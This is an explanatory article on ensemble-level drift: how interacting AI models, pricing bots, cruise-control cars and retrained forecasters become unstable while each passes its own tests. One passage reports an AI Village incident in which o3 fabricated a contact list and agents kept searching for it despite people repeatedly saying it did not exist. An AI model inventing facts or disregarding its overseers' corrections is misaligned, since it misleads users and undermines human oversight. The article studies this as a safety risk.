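# Ensemble-level drift in interacting AI models: how a system can become unstable while every component stays within its bounds

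## What ensemble-level drift is and what a component test can show

Ensemble-level drift is a lasting change in the behaviour of a whole system of interacting AI models that arises from their interaction while each model stays within its own limits. Much simpler programs can produce the same effect. In April 2011, two Amazon sellers offering new copies of an out-of-print textbook on fly genetics each used a program that set its price from the other's. One charged 0.9983 times the rival price, and the other charged 1.270589 times. Each full round of repricing raised both prices by about 27 per cent, and the book reached $23,698,655.93 on 18 April before one of the sellers noticed.

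The biologist Michael Eisen publicized the episode in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), which describes how a postdoc came across the listing while trying to buy the lab a spare copy. Each rule made commercial sense. One seller aimed to have the lowest price by a small margin, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*. The other, Eisen guessed, had no copy in stock and needed a price that would cover buying one. Neither program malfunctioned, and anyone who tested either one by entering a rival price would have found its output correct.

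Each pricing program was a *component*, meaning one model or agent in a system, with its own inputs, outputs and tests. The two programs together formed an *ensemble*, a set of components whose outputs reach one another, either directly or through a shared environment such as an Amazon listing. (Machine-learning researchers often use the word more narrowly, for a group of models whose predictions they average.) A component's *bounds* are the range of behaviour that counts as acceptable for it. A *component test* checks one component alone, on inputs the tester chooses. *Ensemble-level drift* is a lasting movement of the whole system's behaviour away from its intended state, caused by interaction between the components. Someone has to define that intended state separately, because the components' specifications may not contain it. For example, neither pricing program held a figure for what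 the book was worth.

An ensemble can form without anyone designing one. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) count any channel through which one agent affects another as a link, including a file both can read and write. As of mid-2026, they had not seen any of the companies they consulted deliberately connect different agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. But assistants working for different employees could already interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases.

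The phrase "emergent ensemble-level drift" comes from Nagaraj (2026), *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance*, a mathematical treatment of several self-updating models inside one institution. Nagaraj uses it for a regime in which every model satisfies its declared stability bounds but the joint system does not. One of the paper's theorems is a useful result about monitoring, but it does not involve interaction between models. It sets the models' influence on one another to zero and gives each the same small hidden push. Suppose the push raises every model's deviation score to 1.5 times its normal level. No single-model alarm goes off, because those are set at 2 times normal, but the alarm for the total does, because it is set at 1.25 times normal. The joint monitor detects the push because its threshold is tighter, which is reasonable when many models contribute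 to the estimate.

### Problems that look similar

In ordinary model drift, a single model becomes less accurate because its input data have diverged from its training data, or it behaves differently because the provider has updated it without notice. *AI Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a travel assistant instructed to recommend non-stop flights first. It did so for months, but after such an update it sometimes failed to. A tester who runs the same prompts every day can detect this change. The same test would have found nothing wrong with the booksellers' programs, because their answer to a given input never changed.

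The two kinds of drift overlap when other models caused the data to shift. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the Cooperative AI Foundation, identifies the actions and adaptations of other agents as a key source of such shifts. In these cases, retraining only the model whose accuracy has fallen doesn't remove the cause.

Drift also differs from the failure of a single component, even when the damage spreads. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, an earlier Gradient Institute report (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), describes a hypothetical manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K". The purchasing agent relies on the figure and places rush orders for 105,000 units. The consequences are system-wide, but the fault is in the forecasting agent, and a test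 of its chart reading could have found it.

Real cases can combine a component's error with ensemble-level drift. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts in mid-2025. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and every agent that came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people told them repeatedly that it did not exist. Reid and colleagues, who recount the case in the 2026 framework, describe it as a cascade that seeded a drift, because one component's error started it and shared files and persistent memory kept it going. What they call shared-understanding drift, in its pure form, involves no initial error. The agents' common vocabulary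 and conventions diverge from the facts even though each agent reasons validly from the information it has.

Deliberate attack is a third related problem, which Hammond and colleagues put in a separate category. An attacker chooses what some of the components receive, so a defender can try to keep the attacker out, whereas ensemble-level drift involves no attacker. Both may spread through the same links, and a system whose agents accept whatever their peers send is exposed to both.

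### Three outcomes under one name

Even without these cases, "drift" covers outcomes that appear at different times and need different methods to detect. In the most familiar kind, the system starts where it should and gradually moves away, as the book prices did. Rath's *Agent Drift* (2026) uses the term this way, for a progressive degradation of agents' behaviour over long interactions, and proposes an Agent Stability Index to score it. Its evidence comes from systems built on GPT-4 and the Claude 3 series, which are now old models. It shows that drift correlates with worse performance, but its explanation of the causes is partly speculative.

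A system can also be so sensitive to its starting point that nearly identical cases end far apart. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had committees of five language-model agents deliberate for 20 rounds over three policy options. They removed all randomness from the computation, so exact reruns gave identical transcripts. They then tested 20 versions of the scenario that had the same facts and options and differed only in wording or formatting. Across 12 scenarios, the committees' preferences tended to move further apart as the rounds went on, and the final recommendation often flipped.

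Some of this variation was already present without deliberation, when the agents each judged once and independently, but the decisions were often less fragile. A committee like this need not be moving in any particular direction. Each transcript may look well reasoned, and the problem becomes visible only when someone compares several runs from similar starting points.

In the third outcome, a group can behave differently from its members from the first run. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders running on the same model. Each was asked to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points below that of the single agent's program. With the less capable Sonnet 4.6, the difference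 was about 1 point. "Drift" is a loose word for this outcome, which need not involve change over time. The team's behaviour differs from what tests of the single agent would lead one to expect, and comparing the two directly reveals the difference.

### Why passing component tests does not settle the matter

A component test supports the claim that a component's output stays within bounds if its inputs stay within some range. In a working ensemble, those inputs come from the other components, which the test did not include, so the test cannot show that the inputs will stay within that range.

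Suppose both booksellers had wanted to keep the price at or below $100. With their multipliers, the undercutting program stays within that limit whenever the rival price is at most $100.17, but the other program does so only when the rival price is at most $78.70. A tester could confirm both results. Now suppose the undercutter starts at $70. The other program responds with $88.94, the undercutter moves to $88.79, and the other program then sets $112.82. The undercutter has stayed within its limit throughout, but that limit allows it to set prices up to $100, and the other program is only guaranteed to stay within the limit for rival prices up to $78.70.

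One way to draw a conclusion about the whole system from component tests is to show that every output a component may produce lies within the range the next component assumes, and that the system starts within those ranges. Each component's guarantee then holds at every step. Testing the components separately does not establish these conditions.

The simplest reason a component test can miss drift is a *coverage gap*, where the test inputs differ from what the other components send. Hammond and colleagues give the example of a negotiating agent that trained against counterparts with too few tactics and may be disastrously overconfident with new ones. More testing helps, since a tester can record what the other components send and replay it. But if those components adapt, the recording no longer matches what they would send, because that depends on how the component under test responds.

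No amount of replay can close a *composition gap*, in which every component behaves as specified on all inputs but the coupling between them is unstable. Coupling is how strongly one component's output changes another's behaviour, and it is unstable when a small disturbance grows over time instead of dying away. The book prices are the standard example. The product of the two multipliers, which engineers call the loop gain, is about 1.268, and neither program contains that number.

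In Nagaraj's equations, the pattern of connections alone can determine whether a system is stable. If five identical models each return towards their reference state at a rate of 0.10 and all influence each other equally, the system remains stable up to a coupling strength of 0.40. If each influences only its two neighbours in a ring, the limit is 0.124. At a coupling strength of 0.2, the same five models, with the same test results, are therefore stable in the first arrangement and unstable in the second. Nagaraj simulates the equations, not trained networks, so the results show that component tests can miss this instability, but not how often they do.

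Components can also be incompatible without any disturbance growing between them. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, one to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and the other to pull over to the left, following an Indian convention. Either convention works if every driver follows it. Together, the fine-tuned models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the fine-tuning. The experiment was small and the models are now several generations old, but the same reasoning applies to other models.

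With language-model agents, the order in which they speak also matters. *Position* (2026) reports large swings in a system's outcomes when only this order changes and each agent has the same normative instructions. It argues that alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) constrains local behaviour, while the structure of interaction determines the global result. Its full title makes the stronger claim that safety does not depend on model scale or alignment at all. This seems too strong, because when Srinivasan and colleagues kept the team structure fixed and changed only the model, the loss on the sepsis task ranged from about 1 point to 59.

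Finally, the failure may be in a *group property*, one that exists only for the ensemble. For example, no trading program has a market price of its own, so no test of the program can show whether the price is stable. A tester has to observe or simulate the whole market. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost roughly $1 trillion in 15 minutes amid a surge of automated trading. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading algorithms contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances, but did not cause it.

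Component tests are still necessary because, as Reid and colleagues stressed in 2025, every multi-agent system inherits the weaknesses of its agents. They also noted that agents can correct one another's mistakes by voting or averaging their answers. Interaction may make an ensemble more or less stable than its members, and testing the members in isolation cannot show which.

### How the idea entered AI safety

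Hammond and colleagues' taxonomy, published in February 2025, lists "destabilising dynamics" among seven risk factors for multi-agent systems. It treats such a system as a dynamical system, a set of equations for how variables change over time. If the agents are fixed, the variables are their actions and the state of their environment. If the agents learn, their strategies are also variables, and changing a setting such as how much each agent explores can abruptly shift the whole system from one pattern to another.

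The taxonomy's clearest example is Q-learning, a standard method by which an agent learns from rewards. Under modest conditions, a single agent using it will settle on the best strategy, but several agents with partly conflicting goals may cycle between strategies and never settle, even though the learning rule is the same.

Most of this evidence came from small abstract games with simple learners. Hammond and colleagues knew of no chaotic dynamics in the most advanced AI systems of the time. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced the taxonomy, said that most of the dynamics it described had not yet emerged.

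The Gradient Institute's July 2025 report considered the question within a single organisation, starting from the premise that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". The narrow scope makes this claim stronger, because one owner controls every agent and the report excludes attackers and rival companies. Reid and colleagues identified structural causes including dynamical instability, in which agents keep adapting to one another until a settled pattern suddenly breaks down, and path dependence, in which an early misunderstanding becomes steadily harder to undo. They added that updating one agent's software can change the behaviour of the entire system.

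*Agentic Microphysics* (2026) starts from the same premise but is more hopeful, because people design the protocols through which agents interact and can therefore redesign them. In its 2026 framework, the Gradient Institute called the testing problem the agent-system evaluation gap. It recommended assembling all the agents as they will run in deployment and letting them interact over many rounds, reasoning that emergent failures take time to appear. The case of the sepsis teams suggests that some appear within a single project.

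Developers have been slow to adopt such tests. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* looked at system cards, the documents in which developers publish test results for a new model. Apart from some basic capability tests for Anthropic's Opus 5, it found only one multi-agent evaluation, Vending Bench Arena, in which agents compete at running simulated vending machines.

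## How feedback makes stable models unstable together

Take two models that each correct their own errors. Let x(t) stand for how far the first has moved from its intended behaviour at step t, and y(t) for the same quantity in the second. If the models mark essays, x might be the number of points by which the first marks too generously. At every step each model sheds 40 per cent of its own deviation and picks up a fraction c of the other's:

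x(t+1) = 0.6x(t) + c·y(t)

y(t+1) = 0.6y(t) + c·x(t)

Testing either model alone sets c to zero. A deviation of 1 then falls to 0.6 after one step, 0.36 after two, and 0.006 after ten, so both models pass.

Adding the two equations for the coupled models shows that each step multiplies the sum x + y by 0.6 + c, and subtracting them shows that it multiplies the difference x − y by 0.6 − c. Every starting position is a mixture of a sum and a difference, so the larger multiplier, 0.6 + c, determines whether a disturbance dies away. The pair is stable at c = 0.3, where this multiplier is 0.9, but at c = 0.5 it is 1.1 and the disturbance eventually grows by 10 per cent a step. The boundary is at c = 0.4, where each model takes in the same share of its partner's disturbance as it sheds of its own.

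The table gives the first model's deviation when it starts at 1 and the second starts at 0.

| Step | Alone | c = 0.3 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.17 | 1.30 |
| 20 | 0.00004 | 0.06 | 3.36 |

All three columns agree after one step. Even in the unstable pair, the first model stays below its starting value until step eight, so the results of a short joint test could look like a recovery. After two steps of the unstable case, the two models are at 0.61 and 0.60, and the gap keeps shrinking while both move away from zero. Anyone using one model to check the other would therefore see their agreement improve.

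Adding models can have the same effect as strengthening the links between them. Suppose n models all influence one another with c = 0.05, an eighth of the strength that destabilizes a pair. A deviation they all share is multiplied at each step by 0.6 + 0.05(n − 1). With eight models, this multiplier is 0.95. With nine, it is exactly 1, so the deviation neither grows nor fades. Adding a tenth model, even if it is identical to the others, raises the multiplier to 1.05, and the deviation doubles about every 14 steps.

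### Why limits on each model do not prevent drift

In these equations an unstable deviation grows for ever, which no real model's output can do. A mark has a maximum and a probability cannot exceed 1. The function tanh is a convenient way to represent such limits. It leaves numbers near zero almost unchanged and squeezes large ones towards 1 or −1. Passing each update through it gives

x(t+1) = tanh(0.6x(t) + 0.5y(t))

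and the matching equation for y. Suppose too that an alarm sounds if either model's deviation goes beyond 0.8 in either direction.

If the first model starts at 0.01 and the second at zero, both deviations stay below 0.09 for the first 30 steps. They reach about 0.38 by step 50, and by step 70 both models have settled at 0.50, the value that solves x = tanh(1.1x). This steady state is stable, so the pair returns to it after a small disturbance. Starting the first model at −0.01 would take both models to −0.50 instead. Neither case triggers an alarm.

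These models even pass the stricter check from the previous section, which requires every output a component may produce to lie in the range that the next one assumes. If both deviations start within 0.8, the next values cannot exceed tanh(0.88), or about 0.71, so neither model can ever leave its bounds. But staying within bounds does not guarantee that the pair returns to its intended state, and in this case it doesn't return.

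The level at which the models settle depends on how far the coupling exceeds 0.4. At c = 0.41 it is about 0.17, and it would not reach the alarm limit of 0.8 until c was about 0.77, nearly twice the strength at which drift begins. If both models were at 0.50 and an operator restarted one at zero, the other would pull it back up. Reducing the coupling below 0.4 returns both models to zero without a restart.

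### The booksellers' loop

The Amazon prices of 2011 followed a simpler rule than either pair of models, with each seller's program multiplying the other's price by a constant. When the postdoc first found the two new copies, the cheaper one cost $1,730,045.91. By the next day both cost nearly $2.8 million, less than $5,000 apart, and that evening the more expensive copy rose to $3,536,675.57. Multiplying the first price alternately by 1.270589 and 0.9983 reproduces the later prices Eisen recorded to within a few dollars.

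At the loop gain of 1.2684, the price takes eight more rounds to rise from $3.54 million to its peak of $23.70 million. That number of rounds fits Eisen's observation that the cheaper seller repriced once a day. If the climb began near an ordinary price of about $135, it took about 51 rounds, or seven weeks at one round a day. For most of that time, neither seller's price would have looked absurd to someone who saw it only once.

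Unlike the essay markers, the pricing programs had no tendency to return to a particular level. If the undercutting seller had charged 0.78 times the rival price, the product of the two multipliers would have been 0.991 and both prices would have fallen slowly towards zero. Prices would have held steady only if the product were exactly 1. A stable price needs some term that does not come from the other seller, such as the cost of the book. Eisen noted that the programs lacked a sanity check. A simple price cap would have prevented the price that made headlines, but it would have left both books stuck near the cap, much as tanh leaves the two models stuck at 0.50.

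On 19 April the undercutting seller's price fell to $106.23, and the other seller's price soon fell to $134.97, again 1.27059 times as much. So at least one of the rules was still running. Unless the undercutting seller had also changed its rule, the price cut reset the state of the system but didn't change the loop gain.

### The small-gain condition

Engineers have a general test for loops of this kind, the small-gain theorem, which George Zames proved in 1966. A component's *gain* is the largest ratio of its output size to its input size. The theorem states that if two components are each stable and the product of their gains is below 1, the loop they form is stable. If that product is g, a disturbance of size 1 comes back as at most g, then at most g², and so on. The total can never exceed 1 + g + g² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − g) when g is below 1.

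For the essay markers, hold one model's deviation at 1 and wait for the other to settle. It stops where x = 0.6x + c, which is at c/0.4. With c = 0.3 each gain is therefore 0.75, and the loop gain is about 0.56. With c = 0.5 each is 1.25, and the loop gain is about 1.56. (The growth per step is only 1.1 because one full trip round the loop takes several steps.)

Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth (2005), in *An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks*, extended the result to any number of components. They require each component to be *input-to-state stable*, meaning that its state stays within a bound that has one part that fades with time and another that depends on the size of its inputs. The gains of all the links form a matrix. When the gains are simple multipliers, the network is stable if the spectral radius of this matrix is below 1. The spectral radius is the factor by which each application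 of the matrix eventually scales a typical set of disturbances. For n models with c = 0.05, each link has a gain of 0.125 and the spectral radius is 0.125(n − 1), which first exceeds 1 at n = 10, as before.

Component tests can therefore help certify the whole system if they measure each component's gain, which is how strongly its output responds to its inputs, instead of only recording a pass or fail. A tester who also knew which components feed which could multiply the gains and sometimes certify the ensemble without running it.

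"Sometimes" is needed because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the first model still adds half of the second's deviation but the second now subtracts half of the first's, the gains keep the same size and their product is still 1.56, so the condition fails. Yet each step now multiplies the disturbance by √(0.6² + 0.5²), or 0.78, so it fades. A drafting model and a reviewer that pushes back against it might interact this way. Gain measures the size of a response but not its direction, so the theorem has to cover the worst case, in which every response reinforces the last.

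Someone who knows only the gains cannot do much better than the small-gain condition. *The Necessity of the Small-Gain Theorem for Time-Varying and Nonlinear Systems* proves that a modified form of the condition is both necessary and sufficient when a system has to stay stable under every disturbing component of a given class. A developer who connects a model to partners that may change without notice therefore has good reason to keep the loop gain below 1, though one who knows exactly how the partners respond can safely allow a higher gain.

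### What delay does

Delay affects the two pairs differently. Suppose the models that reinforce each other, with c = 0.5, each receive the other's state five steps late. The threshold remains at c = 0.4, because a constant deviation has the same value however old the reading is. Growth slows from 10 per cent a step to about 3 per cent, which makes the drift harder to notice but doesn't prevent it. The same applies when feedback takes months, as it can when developers retrain models on data that other models have shaped.

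When one model corrects the other, delay can make a stable loop unstable. The drafter and reviewer had a multiplier of 0.78 with no delay. If each receives the other's state one step late, the multiplier rises to 0.96. With a two-step delay it reaches 1.004, and a disturbance becomes a slowly growing oscillation. This happens because the reviewer keeps correcting an error that has already gone, which creates an error in the opposite direction. Delay cannot destabilize a loop that meets the small-gain condition, because it changes when a signal arrives but not how large it is, so the loop gain stays the same.

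Ecologists have studied delay in larger networks, where each variable is the population of a species. *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023), a review, describes random networks in which longer delays tend to be destabilizing, and the system becomes unstable beyond a critical delay. Adding delay does not stabilize a network that is unstable without it. *Effect of delay on the emergent stability patterns* (2021) calculated the critical delay for one standard population model and confirmed it by simulation. Beyond that delay, the populations settled into a lasting movement around their old resting point instead of growing without limit, so this system too was unstable but bounded.

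### Many models with random influences

So far every link has had the same strength. In 1972 Robert May, a physicist who had turned to ecology, asked what happens when a large number of variables affect one another at random. Each variable in May's model would return to equilibrium by itself, at a rate set to 1. Any two interact with probability C, and the effects are as likely to be positive as negative, with a typical size σ (strictly, their standard deviation). With S variables, the system is almost certainly stable if

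σ√(SC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if the left side is greater than 1. For a self-damping rate other than 1, that rate takes the place of the 1.

In a system of 100 models, each linked to a tenth of the others with influences of typical size 0.3, σ√(SC) is 0.3 × √10, or 0.95, and the system is just stable. With 120 models it is 1.04, and the system is unstable. The change is abrupt, and more so in systems with more variables, so an operator who enlarges a system step by step may see very little warning in its past behaviour.

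The square root in May's rule arises because influences that are equally likely to push a model up or down mostly cancel out, and what remains grows with the square root of the number of sources. The essay markers with identical links of 0.05 became unstable at the tenth model. If those links kept their size but had random signs, May's rule would put the limit at about 64 models. Agents that run on the same underlying model may well push one another in the same direction, and for them the smaller limit, near ten, is the better guide.

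May's rule also assumes that S is large, that disturbances around the equilibrium are small, and that each influence is independent of all the others. Real networks often have structure, which can affect their stability. Using earlier computer experiments by Gardner and Ashby, May pointed out that essentially no systems of 12 variables with 15 per cent of the possible links were stable, but that 35 per cent were stable when the same number of links joined variables only within three separate groups of four.

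A long dispute among ecologists followed, according to the Allesina Lab, because natural communities persist even though they contain many species in dense webs. Part of the answer is that the influences between species come in pairs. *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* extends May's rule to such pairs and finds that predator and prey, whose effects on each other have opposite signs, stabilize a network, while competitors and mutually helpful species destabilize it. A network of predators and prey can remain stable at any size and complexity if the pairs are tightly coupled.

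The drafter and reviewer are a pair of the first kind, and two models that copy each other's judgements resemble mutually helpful species. The ecological result is not a safe design rule, because it assumes that the response is immediate, and a reviewer working from an old draft may do harm. It does show that the signs of the links, and how they are paired, can matter as much as the number of links and their strength.

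### Cars that follow safely and still make a jam

Adaptive cruise control provides evidence from real machines. The system measures the distance and speed of the car in front and adjusts its own car's speed to keep a set gap. In a line of such cars, each car affects only the cars behind it, so there is no feedback loop. Dashkovskiy and colleagues note that a chain of stable components is itself stable, and every car behind the leader settles down once the leader holds a steady speed. But a disturbance may grow as it passes from one car to the next.

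Traffic engineers therefore distinguish plant stability from string stability. A car is *plant stable* if it settles at the right gap when nothing disturbs it. A line of cars is *string stable* if a disturbance at the head is smaller by the time it reaches the tail. Plant stability is a property of individual cars, and it does not guarantee string stability.

In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. In most of the tests, one car followed another whose speed changes were planned. They had no access to the control software, so they fitted a standard equation to each car's behaviour and analysed the equation. By this analysis, all seven models were string unstable at both the shortest and the longest following distance.

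They then checked the result on the road with eight cars. The leader, driving at 50 mph, abruptly slowed by 6 mph, and each of the seven identical cars following it under cruise control braked harder than the one ahead. The last car slowed by 25 mph, which took it below its cruise control's minimum speed, so the driver had to take over. An increase from 6 to 25 mph over seven followers is an average gain of 1.23 per car. The fitted equations had predicted that the last car would slow only to about 33 mph, so the method may underestimate the instability.

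*Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) gives a separate formula for each kind of stability. In the equation that Gunter and colleagues used, both kinds depend on the car's target time gap T, how strongly it corrects its distance (k₁), and how strongly it matches the leader's speed (k₂). If delay is ignored, a car settles behind a steady leader whenever all three are positive, but string stability also requires k₁T² + 2k₂T to be at least 2. For the car in the eight-car test, this sum is 0.59 at the shortest following distance and 0.74 at the longest, and it is below 0.9 for all 14 combinations of car model and setting. The result can therefore be explained without sensor delay, which the fits put at between 0.15 and 0.99 seconds.

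The formula also shows why a longer gap helps. In the simulations by Gunter and colleagues, the slowdown grew more slowly at the longest following distance for almost every car. Results also differed widely among the car models classed as unstable. One, at its shortest following distance, could sustain a line of at most four cars before its cruise control would have disengaged, while another could sustain 15.

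Later tests mostly gave the same result. Korbmacher and colleagues describe one from 2020 at the AstaZero track in Sweden, where five cars from four manufacturers took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to respond and the line was again unstable. Researchers found the same with ten cars at the ZalaZONE proving ground in Hungary in 2021. On public roads, seven cars covered almost 500 km as a group, and lines of more than three or four became too unstable to keep together. The reviewers attribute the instability to manufacturers' preference for a smooth ride, which makes each car comfortable for its occupants but slow to respond, and this disrupts the traffic behind it.

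Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026), in *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, fitted a car-following equation to recorded trips by human drivers and automated vehicles, then simulated lines of 100 vehicles with different mixtures of the two. Most individual gains were close to 1. At 10 metres per second, however, disturbances in the worst mixtures grew about 3.5-fold from head to tail (at the 95th percentile of the simulated lines). If all 99 followers contributed equally, each would have a gain of about 1.013, which would be very hard to tell from 1 in a test with two cars.

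The amplification was weaker at higher speeds, at most about 1.4-fold at 20 metres per second and below 1.05-fold at 30. It was strongest where automated vehicles were common and drove one behind another, so that similar responses compounded. Alternating them with human drivers partly interrupted the build-up. The waves that grew had periods of about a minute or more, and Lyu and colleagues warn that short experiments may miss them. But they fitted the equation to four-second stretches of driving, so the response to a minute-long wave is itself an extrapolation.

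It is less clear whether human drivers do better. Gunter and colleagues cautioned that cruise control might still amplify disturbances less than human drivers do, and left the comparison to others. Zhou, Jin and colleagues attempted it in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026). In an experiment in Hefei, China, a line of 25 human drivers absorbed small fluctuations and no jam formed. A simulated line using the cruise-control parameters that Gunter's team measured produced six bands of slow traffic.

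Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the variety in human driving, especially a habit of leaving disproportionately more room above a certain speed. That is plausible, but they compared real drivers with an equation, because there is no large set of recordings from real lines of cruise-control cars. Human drivers can also form jams spontaneously, as 22 of them did when told to circle a track in a 2008 experiment that Korbmacher and colleagues describe. The road tests support the narrower claim that a car can pass every test of its own behaviour and still amplify a disturbance for the cars behind it.

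### Applying the mathematics to language-model agents

Deviation is harder to define for a language model than for a car, whose speed anyone can measure. The small-gain condition also requires the largest response to any possible input, which is harder still to find. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) derives a stability condition for an AI agent in a feedback loop, but notes that its assumptions may be difficult to check when the agent relies on a language model. Like the small-gain theorem, the condition is sufficient and conservative, and it covers only one agent. In a system with several, different agents may control the relevant quantities, so no single agent could certify that the whole system is stable.

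*Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) tested the spectral radius as a predictor of stability in language-model agents connected as a chain, a star with one agent at the centre, or a mesh. The chain had the smallest spectral radius, equal to 1, so it should have been the most stable, but it had the largest error. The paper's explanation is that the spectral radius describes how one existing disturbance grows, whereas most of the error in this task came from small random deviations that each agent added. A version of the measure that accounted for these deviations correctly ranked the chain as the worst.

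The example of the essay markers shows how the two effects combine. Suppose each model also makes a small random error at every step, independent of the other's. Alone, a model's deviation has a standard deviation 1.25 times that of the individual errors, because each error fades quickly. With c = 0.3, the ratio is about 1.8. With c = 0.39, the pair is still stable by every criterion above, but disturbances die away so slowly that errors accumulate, and each model typically deviates about four times as far as it would alone.

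## Models retrained on data that other models have shaped

When a traffic app forecasts a long delay on a road, it sends some of its users another way, and the delay turns out shorter than it would have been. Researchers use the term *performative prediction* for cases like this, where deploying a model changes the outcome it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and two colleagues formalized the idea in 2020. When the developer retrains the model on recent traffic, the data already contain the effect of the last version. If several apps cover the same road, each also trains on the effects of the others. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to many models and uses this situation as one of its examples.

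Models can shape each other's data even when they serve different people. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, includes the case of banks that each have their own customers, who also pay attention to what the other banks do.

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data it has helped to produce gives the same model back. Suppose that the delay on the road, in minutes, is

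delay = 10 − 0.4 × (sum of all the apps' forecasts)

and that at each retraining every developer refits its model to the last delay, so that the new forecast equals it. With one app, the stable forecast is 7.14 minutes, because 10 − 0.4 × 7.14 is again 7.14. A forecast that is 1 minute too high makes the next one 0.4 minutes too low, so the multiplier is −0.4 and errors die away. With three apps the stable forecast is 4.55 minutes, but if all three are 1 minute too high, the next forecasts are 1.2 minutes too low.

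| Retraining | One app | Three apps | Three apps, half steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 8.00 | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 6.80 | 5.20 | 4.55 |
| 3 | 7.28 | 3.76 | 4.55 |
| 4 | 7.09 | 5.49 | 4.55 |
| 5 | 7.16 | 3.41 | 4.55 |

A delay cannot fall below zero, so the three apps' swings eventually stop growing. The forecast reaches zero by the 13th retraining. After that, it alternates between 0 and 10 minutes and is wrong by 10 minutes every time.

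A developer who tested only their own model would not find the fault. If one of the three models is retrained repeatedly while the other two leave their forecasts unchanged, the multiplier is −0.4 and the process converges. A test on the latest data would show no error at all, since each refitted model matches the last delay exactly.

The last column of the table shows a remedy. Instead of adopting the last delay as its forecast, each app moves only a fraction η of the way towards it. With n apps the multiplier becomes 1 − η(1 + 0.4n), and the forecasts converge if

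η < 2/(1 + 0.4n)

The limit on step size is 0.91 for three apps, 0.40 for ten and 0.05 for a hundred. A step size of 0.5 is safe for up to seven apps. When an eighth app joins with the same setting, the multiplier becomes −1.1 and all eight begin to oscillate, even though the first seven developers have changed nothing.

Smaller steps work here because the apps overshoot. Some predictions instead push the outcome in their own direction, as when a forecast of rising prices leads people to buy. In that case the sign in the equation would be plus, and three models would have a multiplier of 1 + 0.2η. That is above 1 for every positive η, so smaller steps would slow the drift but not stop it.

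### From oscillation to chaos

The three apps oscillate regularly, but Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, proved that models predicting a shared outcome can also behave chaotically. One of their examples is a group of hedge funds that forecast a price and then move it by trading on the forecast. Each fund's forecast is a weighted sum of several features, such as macroeconomic figures, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The weights that determine the actual price are a fixed set minus each fund's weights multiplied by its influence, a number that can stand for its capital. The funds' influences add up to the collective influence, L.

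After each round, a fund shifts weight towards the features that would have reduced its squared error. It uses *exponentiated gradient descent*, which multiplies each weight by an exponential factor and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. A learning rate η sets the size of the shifts.

Piliouras and Yu show that, for any given influences, the forecasts converge to the stable point if the learning rates are small enough. The funds may start from any positive weights and use different rates, as long as the ratio between the rates stays within a limit. The theorem also has technical conditions, for example that no feature duplicates the others. In this model the stable point also minimizes the funds' total error, which is not always true in performative prediction.

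The chaos theorem instead fixes the learning rate and lets L grow. With two features and the same rate for all the funds, the system becomes chaotic in Li and Yorke's sense once L passes some threshold. This means there is an uncountable set of starting points for which the paths from any two repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and separate again.

The proof gives every fund the same starting weights. Because they also share a learning rate, they remain identical, and because two weights add up to 1, a single number p, the weight on the first feature, describes the whole system. It changes by the rule

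p → p / (p + (1 − p)e^(a(p − b)))

where b is the stable value and a is proportional to η(1 + L). When L is large enough, some starting value rises at the first step and lies below where it began after the third. By known theorems, a path like this implies cycles of every length, and chaos.

In the paper's simulation, b is 0.7 and a is 20η(1 + L). With η = 0.05 and L = 14, the rule takes p from 0.20 to 1.00, then to 0.84, 0.39, 0.98 and 0.47. The movement was still irregular when the funds estimated the direction of each update from noisy samples.

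Under the same rule, a component test can miss chaos. Near the stable value, each step multiplies a small deviation by 1 − 4.2η(1 + L), so p settles only if η is below about 0.48/(1 + L). The limit for the traffic apps has the same form. A single fund with an influence of 0.5 has a multiplier of 0.69 and converges smoothly. Twenty-eight such funds raise L to 14.

Piliouras and Yu point out that one fund with an influence of 14 would be just as chaotic, so the cause is total influence, and extra funds matter because they add to it. The theorem is also weaker than the word "chaos" suggests. It establishes that erratic starting points exist among states in which all the funds are identical, but it does not cover how a typical starting point behaves. Real funds differ in their methods and do not all retrain at the same time.

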